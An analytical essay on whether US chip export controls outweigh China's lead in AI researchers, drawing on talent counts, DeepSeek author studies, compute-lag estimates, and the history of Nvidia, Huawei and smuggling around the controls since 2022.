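# The argument that compute and chip export controls outweigh China's AI talent advantage

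## What the argument claims about chips and researchers

China produces more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, but American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips. Some analysts in the United States argue that access to those chips matters more than the supply of skilled people in determining which country can build the most capable AI. If they are right, the US government can hold China back by stopping companies from selling it the chips, however good Chinese researchers become. The policy is still in dispute. In December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, described a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, but thought a middle path was more likely than either.

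### A strong claim and a weaker one

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, makes the boldest version of the argument. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that only well-enforced US export controls could keep China from getting that many. He therefore called such controls "the most important determinant" of whether the world ends up unipolar, with only the United States and its allies holding these systems, or bipolar, with China holding them too. Amodei was disagreeing with the many commentators who took the success of R1, a model the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had released a week earlier, as proof that the controls had failed.

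The claim is that export controls outweigh China's talent advantage if they are well enforced, so leaky controls do not refute it. It is also compatible with a high opinion of Chinese engineers. Amodei calls DeepSeek's staff very talented and cites them as evidence that China is a serious competitor.

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a more modest claim. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen (2025) called the disparity in computing resources "the largest single advantage" that the United States has over China. This ranks only American advantages, so China could still be ahead on much else, and Allen says in the same sentence that China has many advantages of its own. He also calls the execution of the controls flawed, and he thinks no US policy could persuade Beijing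 to give up on making its own chips. In his view, controls can make that effort as expensive and complicated as possible. This is a case for buying time, though he does not say in his testimony how many years. At the same hearing, Chhabra (2025) named energy, talent and computing power as the critical resources and said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", which comes close to conceding that China leads on talent.

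If China obtained millions of good chips through smuggling or from its own factories, the unipolar world in Amodei's version of the argument would be gone, while the advantage in Allen's version would only shrink.

### What chips do, and when they are the bottleneck

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend line is the strongest Chinese one. Compute is the computing power that such chips supply. Developers use some of it for training, which makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, and some for inference, which runs the finished model for users. They also need compute for experiments, which outsiders tend to forget. Allen illustrated this with DeepSeek's own figures in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee earlier in 2025. The final training run of the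 company's V3 model used about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That sum excludes the hundreds of experiments before the run and everything after it.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of chips used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly 25,000 and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Allen told the Senate that the largest cluster in March 2025 held more than 200,000 chips, and that leading chips had a market price of $25,000 to $60,000 each. At those prices, the chips alone for a cluster of that size would cost between $5 billion and $12 billion.

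An export control here is a US rule that requires a company to get a government licence, which officials often refuse, before sending certain chips, chipmaking tools or services to China. Such a rule matters most if chips are the binding constraint, meaning the resource whose shortage limits output, so that more of anything else helps little. For example, if a lab has 200 researchers with ideas worth testing but only enough chips to test twenty ideas at once, more chips would let it test more of them, while hiring another 200 researchers would only add to the ideas waiting. China as a whole is in this position only if its labs have more good ideas than hardware to test them on, its own factories can't make up the difference, and its researchers can't easily find ways to manage with less hardware. Most of the disagreement is about the last condition, which is why the number and quality of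 China's researchers matter to the argument.

### Where the researchers come from and where they work

Most counts of leading AI researchers are based on a method used by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo sampled researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and recorded where each worked and where each had earned an undergraduate degree (a proxy for country of origin). Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that the share of Chinese origin rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the matching figures by place of work.

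Two teams have since applied the method to the 2025 conference. In March 2026 The Economist published results from a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. In September 2026 Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the newest and largest count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* They used AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors.

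| Conference year and source | Chinese origin | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo (origin), Sheehan and Zhuang (work) | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, The Economist | about 50% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 34% |

China's talent advantage is very large when researchers are counted by origin. Only 13% of authors in the Carnegie count took their first degree in the United States. China's lead is five to seven percentage points when researchers are counted by place of work, which is more relevant to what a country's labs can achieve, and that lead did not exist before the 2025 conference. The two measures differ largely because many Chinese graduates work for American employers. The Economist found that roughly 35% of authors at US institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree, about the same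 share as had an American one.

Most Chinese-origin researchers already in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at US institutions six years later, ten in China and three elsewhere. One of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, so the number of researchers who return can understate the effect of their return. The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. In the Carnegie figures, the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, which Ma and Yang attribute to a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules.

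Differences of a few percentage points are too small to rely on. The Carnegie count puts the US share of workplaces in 2022 at 46%, while Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 42%. The Carnegie count also shows the Chinese-trained share of America's researchers rising by four points after 2022, but The Economist's figure of 35% is below the 38% that KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites for 2022. The results also depend on definitions. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) gave the United States the larger share of top researchers, but reported that China produces more graduates with relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates. MacroPolo's rule classifies someone with a first degree from Beijing and a doctorate from Pittsburgh as Chinese, while a count by last degree would classify the same person as American.

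Counts based on NeurIPS papers may also overstate China's AI talent. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's habit of releasing models openly may encourage publication, whereas America's best researchers increasingly work in labs that keep their results secret. The Economist also looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. None of these counts measures how much one more researcher adds to a lab's output, which is what the argument about chips depends on.

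### The people behind DeepSeek

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), written for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, examines the researchers behind a successful lab. It covers the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers, which appeared between January 2024 and January 2025. Zegart and Johnston searched for each person in OpenAlex, an open research catalogue that lists every author's papers, citations and institutions. They found profiles for 211 people and affiliation histories for 201.

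Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine, about a quarter, had a US affiliation at some point, 31 of them for a single year. As of 2025, 171 were in China and 15 in the United States. Zegart and Johnston dispute press descriptions of DeepSeek's staff as inexperienced. The median author had 249 citations and an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. For the 265 authors listed on the report on OpenAI's o1 model, the medians were 338 and 6. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train world-class AI researchers at home, and that export controls and spending on compute cannot by themselves meet this challenge. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which covers seven papers and 356 authors. The share with only Chinese affiliations was 53.5%, and 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries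 ended up in China.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others, because OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with namesakes. It has to work out which papers belong to which person, and Chinese names in Roman letters are easy to confuse. The US affiliations in the 2025 study include Pfizer, Amgen, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer centre in Houston, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Zegart and Johnston also put Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, which is hard to reconcile with his career running a Chinese hedge fund. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, a post to the OpenAlex user forum, describes a record that seems to mix one author with a biomedical researcher.

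Errors of this kind would not overturn the main finding and might even strengthen it, because false American affiliations make a team look less home-grown than it is. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1 held a degree from outside China. The citation comparison is less reliable, as is the account of researchers returning with American training, because one misfiled paper could look like a year in the United States. The author lists also include more than researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

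Even perfect data on DeepSeek's authors could not show that people mattered more than chips, because the study covers only one company, and that company was not short of chips. Amodei cites reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which he guesses is within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. To separate the two causes, one would want to study a lab with equally good people and far fewer chips.

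### The case for talent as the decisive resource

Those who put people first point out that a licence rule can stop a shipment of chips but cannot control what an engineer knows. Zegart and Johnston call knowledge "the ultimate portable weapon". Much of a lab's know-how, such as which experiments failed or how to keep a long training run stable, is never published and spreads when people change jobs. Li, an analyst at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, calls this "the tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), but argues that it stops moving when governments tighten visas and scrutinise travel. States can therefore obstruct the spread of know-how through visa rules, though these may backfire. A summary of the DeepSeek study by the Hoover Institution warns that restrictions on Chinese students could speed up the training of talent inside China. It also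 says that hardware controls may slow China's progress but will not stop it.

Better methods can also substitute for chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's cheap and capable models to better memory management and synthetic data, and says Chinese labs are working around their hardware limits. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be accelerating China's progress, because scarcity pushes engineers towards efficiency. Amodei disputes this, saying the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated. The Chatham House piece accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, so it better supports the view that talent partly makes up for a shortage of chips than the view that it fully does.

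A broader version appears in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which attributes the core of the competition to cultural and structural conditions rather than chips or subsidies. That may well explain how China came so far, but China could owe its rise to its researchers and still be short of chips. Amodei is asking what the United States can still withhold, and Washington has little influence over Tsinghua graduates who never meant to leave Beijing.

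Several parties to this debate stand to gain from winning it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese labs and benefits from controls that slow them, although he denies that the controls are a way to avoid competition. Universities such as Stanford, where Zegart and Johnston work, would benefit from a national effort to attract and keep foreign students. Nvidia, which opposes tight controls, sells the chips. Allen put its disclosed sales to China at more than $9 billion for the year from October 2022. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that for a country to lead in AI "winning developers is everything", and many of the developers he wants to win are potential Nvidia customers in China.

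## Why more chips could outweigh better researchers

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei compares the value of researchers and chips by asking how much training compute a good idea saves. Headcounts and chip counts alone can't show which matters more, because they are in different units.

### Ideas and chips on one scale

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the pattern that models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

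Amodei calls an idea that halves the compute needed for a given result a 2x compute multiplier. Such an idea would cut the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. He writes that every leading lab regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and very occasionally finds one of about 10x. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by about 1.68x a year. In 2025 he guessed that the rate was about 4x, so a model of the same quality would cost a quarter as much to train a year later.

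Amodei expects labs to use at least as many chips even as training gets cheaper, because a smarter model is worth so much that they will spend every saving on getting one. In his example, a lab with $10 million that finds a 2x multiplier would still spend $10 million and reach about 46%. A rival with $100 million that adopts the same idea would reach about 66%, putting it 20 points ahead even if it had no part in the discovery. More chips can therefore outweigh better researchers when good ideas spread quickly.

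In 2024, a new use of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good answers, made it possible for a lab with fewer chips to keep up. Until then, labs had mostly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They then began to add a second stage, which used RL to teach models to reason at length before answering. Labs were still spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei thought that DeepSeek had probably made R1 very cheaply once it had V3, and that such opportunities would soon vanish as every lab spent more on RL.

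He was right about how much RL would matter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, leaves out whatever RL adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149, according to 机器之心's Chinese press report on Kaplan's post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better methods may not account for the whole rise, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that labs also increased their inference compute over the same few months.

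### From DeepSeek-V3 to millions of chips

Amodei argued that V3 was good work but consistent with these trends. If costs fall by 4x a year, a lab should be able to match a year-old American model for a quarter of the price. He judged V3 to be about 2x worse than those models on the scaling curve, which would halve the expected cost again, so a model that cost 8x less would be on trend. The reported figures roughly fit this estimate. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought it was new and important that a Chinese company was the first to reach the expected cost.

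DeepSeek achieved its results with a reported 50,000 chips, which would have cost about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major US labs had two or three times as many, and he expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of computing clusters.

Amodei argues that whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar depends on whether China can get millions of chips, far more than DeepSeek's scale required. Those chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He thought the AI that millions of chips made possible would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In a unipolar world, the United States and its allies might use their systems to build still better ones and so make a temporary lead last.

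Amodei writes that in a bipolar world, even if the two countries were level in AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, and might end up ahead in everything. So he wants to withhold chips partly because he fears the United States would lose if both sides had them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks why model capabilities should be decisive while engineering talent, manufacturing and energy matter less. Amodei's answer depends on how capable the AI is. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that he has in mind systems like a new country of 10 million people, every one a polymath of Nobel Prize standard. Such systems would outweigh any difference in the supply of graduates, but much weaker ones might not.

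Amodei's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 have had mixed results, with a year still to run. AI that beats almost all humans at almost everything has not arrived. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thought in November that AI was a couple of months to a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and expected it to match experts in every field by 2030. Amodei was right that AI would help make better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this is the main reason progress has been drastically faster since about the summer. His prediction of multi-billion-dollar training runs looks weaker, at least for most of his own company's models.

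Amodei still wants the controls. In a September essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

### How many months a chip gap is worth

Amodei's essay doesn't say how long a shortage of chips would hold China back, but a simple formula gives a rough answer. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, a the yearly gain from methods, and c the yearly growth of compute. Multiplying methods by compute gives what researchers call effective compute, which grows by a factor of a × c each year. A follower with the same methods and 1/R of the compute has 1/R of the leader's effective compute, so it has to wait until growth makes up a factor of R. The lag in years is therefore

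lag = ln(R) / ln(a × c)

Common estimates in early 2025 were that methods improved 3x a year and training compute grew 4.6x a year, for a combined 13.8x. At that rate, if the leader has twenty times as much compute, the follower lags by ln(20) / ln(13.8) years, or about 14 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that methods improve faster than this, by about 6x a year. The estimate is based on a single scale of capability that combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The table shows how much the answer depends on these rates.

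| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth of compute | Lag at a threefold gap | Lag at a twentyfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.6x | 5 months | 14 months |
| 6x | 4.6x | 4 months | 11 months |
| 6x | none | 7 months | 20 months |

The bottom row describes labs whose training runs have stopped growing, so methods alone drive progress. The follower waits longer in this case because its own compute isn't growing either.

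The formula makes the strong assumptions that R and the growth rates are constant and that capability depends only on methods and training compute. It also assumes that a new method reaches both sides at once, but American labs keep secrets. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. On the other hand, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, a practice known as distillation, and could steal algorithms outright.

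DeepSeek provides a rough check. A threefold gap in chips, the top of Amodei's range, implies a lag of five months at the early-2025 rates, but Amodei thought V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Either DeepSeek had less compute to spare for training than its stock of chips suggests, or something other than chips was also holding it back.

If the compute gap stayed at twentyfold, China would reach any given level of AI capability about a year after the United States. That is closer to Allen's case for buying time than to a lasting unipolar world, which would require the gap to keep growing or the United States to do something decisive during its year ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making sure its own systems were safe.

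Better researchers could close the gap if their methods were 20x better than the leader's. On Amodei's scale, that would take one of the rare 10x discoveries plus a 2x discovery, and American labs would have to miss both. China would also have to keep both secret, whereas DeepSeek usually publishes its methods. A steady 2x edge would save only about three months at early-2025 rates. To catch up gradually over three years, Chinese labs would need to improve their methods by about 8x a year while American labs improved theirs by 3x.

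### The case that methods now drive progress

The best evidence against Amodei comes from his own company, Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that progress in algorithms had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) suspects that the largest Claude models used more.

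An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, for about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A stock of 50,000 would need two months, and DeepSeek's would need longer because some of its reported chips were weaker models. A Chinese company with tens of thousands of good chips could therefore train a model using 10²⁶ operations, if it knew how. This is a problem for the step in Amodei's argument from powerful AI to millions of chips, at least if that step is about the final training run.

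The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on its own codebase. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Either better methods or bigger training runs could explain the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then combined two years of ordinary research with compute it had not yet used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so the new pace looks steep partly because the old one was so slow. Broader capability scores have not sped up nearly as much.

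Even if methods explain most of the progress over time, they may not explain why one lab is ahead of another at a given moment. If both labs gain the same 6x a year from better methods, that gain explains none of the gap between them. When methods improve faster, a given chip advantage does amount to fewer months of lead, as the first two rows of the table show. But methods would favour China only if its labs found better ones than American labs do, and finding them also takes chips.

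### Experiments also need chips

Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes compute multipliers to both researchers who think of ideas and experiments that show which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

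Suppose a Chinese lab has as many researchers as an American lab, and they are equally good, but it has only a twentieth of the research compute. In this model, the Chinese lab finds improvements at 26% of the American lab's pace. To keep up, it would need nearly twelve times as much research labour, from more researchers or better ones. By Carnegie's count of where leading researchers work, China's advantage is about 1.2 to 1. An advantage of that size would raise the Chinese lab's pace from 26% to 29%.

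These percentages rest on exponents that modellers chose and nobody has measured well. They also leave out copying, which takes fewer resources than discovery and matters most for a follower. Still, under any exponents near these, a modest advantage in headcount would not offset a twentyfold disadvantage in research compute. A talent advantage could offset it only if the best Chinese researchers were far better at choosing which experiments to run, and we can't determine that from conference papers.

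Copying also works less well for a lab with few chips, because some methods are useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design that activates only part of the model at a time cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A lab that has only enough chips for small experiments might test such a design, see almost no benefit and drop it.

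People who want to slow AI down also focus on limiting research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap on the compute labs use to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) by about a year. This is a rough estimate of the effect of limiting compute while labs keep all their staff.

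### Chips that stand in for researchers

Labs can now also use chips to do some of the work they used to hire people for, by running capable models that write code, set up experiments and analyse the results. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before.

Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double overall progress through software alone. Because training compute also contributes to capabilities, multipliers would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up discovery by some factor with the same compute takes the square of that factor in labour, or four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to roughly 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report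 about 12x. She doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much through hiring, however many people it added.

If she is right, a difference of a few percentage points in a country's share of the world's AI researchers matters very little compared with access to a strong model and the chips to run it. A Chinese lab could also use AI to do research, but with a twentieth of the compute, it could run only about a twentieth as many copies of the same model. Human researchers would still matter for deciding what to try, as long as AI falls short of the best of them.

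The size of the effect is uncertain. Self-reports are weak evidence, and METR (2026) urged great caution about earlier ones of around 2x and 4x. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) suspects that Anthropic's speed-up comes only from the shift to RL, which OpenAI made in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Tadepalli accepts that AI is helping but thinks Anthropic probably expanded its research compute at the same time, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The chips that run the experiments would account for most of that difference.

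## What the chip rules have done since October 2022

A compute gap holds China back only while the United States can maintain it, by keeping American chips out of China and keeping China from making good ones of its own. The US government has tried to do both since October 2022, but it was slow to close some loopholes, and it relaxed some of the restrictions in 2025 and 2026.

### The four chokepoints

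The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. The rules restricted AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment, and the components inside that equipment. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Allen described the controls as pressure on four chokepoints, parts of the chip supply chain that American companies dominate and China can't easily replace.

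The restrictions support each other. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from a foreign factory, so the rules barred factories anywhere in the world from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. The company might instead use a Chinese factory, so the rules cut those factories off from advanced American equipment. China might build its own equipment, so the rules also restricted American components for that equipment.

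The controls applied only to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second figure, the interconnect speed, matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. By requiring both speeds, the administration could leave alone the powerful chips in game consoles, which work by themselves. Officials would consider licence applications with a presumption of denial.

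Allen expected the controls to have more effect over time, because the administration planned to keep the thresholds fixed while chips elsewhere improved. But he noted that the rules didn't cover Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, which could buy more chips than they needed and smuggle the rest into China. He also thought the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had too little money and too few staff.

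### How Nvidia kept selling

Nvidia found a way around the thresholds almost at once, as Allen explains in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025). Officials had assumed that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a better one within the rules. They didn't know that Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to bring the interconnect speed below the threshold, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with a slower interconnect, took only minor re-engineering.

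Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government understood the problem by December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) changed the thresholds to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 in October 2023. Before then, Chinese companies legally bought very large numbers of these chips. DeepSeek later reported training V3 on H800s.

DeepSeek trained on chips that the first rules had let through by mistake, so its success is weak evidence against controls in general. But the episode also weakens the case for relying on well-enforced controls. The US government took ten months to close a loophole it already knew about, and ten months can be most of a country's lead in AI.

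### Smuggled chips and Huawei's stockpile

Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle chips while they could buy the A800 and H800 legally. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. That year, reporters from the technology news site The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in Chinese transactions. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers, which they then showed to inspectors.

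Together, the eight networks handled at least $800 million. At $25,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would buy roughly 13,000 to 32,000 chips, enough to supply a serious lab but far fewer than the millions in Amodei's argument. The true total could be much higher, since these are only the networks that reporters found.

Huawei obtained far more through TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Shell companies placed the orders to hide that Huawei was the customer. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so Huawei had enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter fail during packaging, as industry sources estimated. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C had about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 for inference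 but was unattractive for training. At that rate, 750,000 910Cs could do the inference work of 450,000 H100s, more than twice the number in the world's largest cluster at the time.

Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. Washington's plan to restrict this memory leaked in August 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't impose the controls until December. By then, according to CSIS's sources, Huawei had stockpiled enough for at least a year of production.

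Once the stockpile of TSMC dies runs out, Huawei will depend mainly on SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. Allen's sources put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work fully, at about 20%, or 16 good dies from a wafer of 80. The Financial Times reported 40%, which Allen's sources rejected. Allen suggests that the higher figure might include chips that work but perform poorly. SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers a month with its best process, 7-nanometre, and aimed to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025. The table applies CSIS's figures for dies and packaging losses to both production levels, as if SMIC made only Ascend chips.

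| 7 nm wafers a month | Yield | Good dies a month | Working 910Cs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 1,600,000 | 600,000 |

Real output would be lower, because Huawei also needs SMIC's capacity for phones and laptops, and memory could run short. Even a third of the figure in the middle row would still be more than a million chips a year. Allen concluded in March 2025 that Huawei would have millions of Ascends within a year or two. That would meet Amodei's test for quantity but not for quality, since the chips were much worse than Nvidia's for training and their software crashed often. Allen thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive controls.

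Most of these figures come from sources CSIS doesn't name. The claim about TSMC has some outside support, because a Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. Two groups of anonymous sources disagree about the yield, which matters a great deal because doubling it doubles the number of chips. Huawei's position in China has strengthened since then. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote in August that Chinese-made chips had cornered the country's market. But Beijing was restricting imports by then, so a large market share doesn't show that Chinese chips had caught up with foreign ones.

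### The H20 and H200 reversals

After the October 2023 update, Nvidia sold China the H20, a weaker chip suited mainly to inference, and reportedly shipped a million of them in 2024. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and began issuing licences for it again in July. In August it announced a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the proceeds. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China that quarter and said the government had not yet published a regulation on the payment.

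President Trump then agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. Chinese buyers also had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

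*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but James reported that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

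Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but had stopped shipping them. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

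The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $25,000 each, those chips would cost $15 billion, about six times the quarter's licensed sales, and Kessler had said in July that hardly any had arrived. But if the report is roughly right, Beijing has kept more H200s out of the mainland than it has let in. A shortage of compute in China in late 2026 is therefore partly Beijing's choice, and supporters of the American controls can't credit them with all of it.

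### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese lab can also rent time on restricted chips in another country instead of importing them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the overseas branches of Chinese companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this rule remained in force in 2026. The rule addressed the weakness that Allen had noticed in 2022, but a Malaysian company, for example, could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

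The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, a day before the formal filing, so reports differ on its date. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from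 then to get a licence.

The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model.

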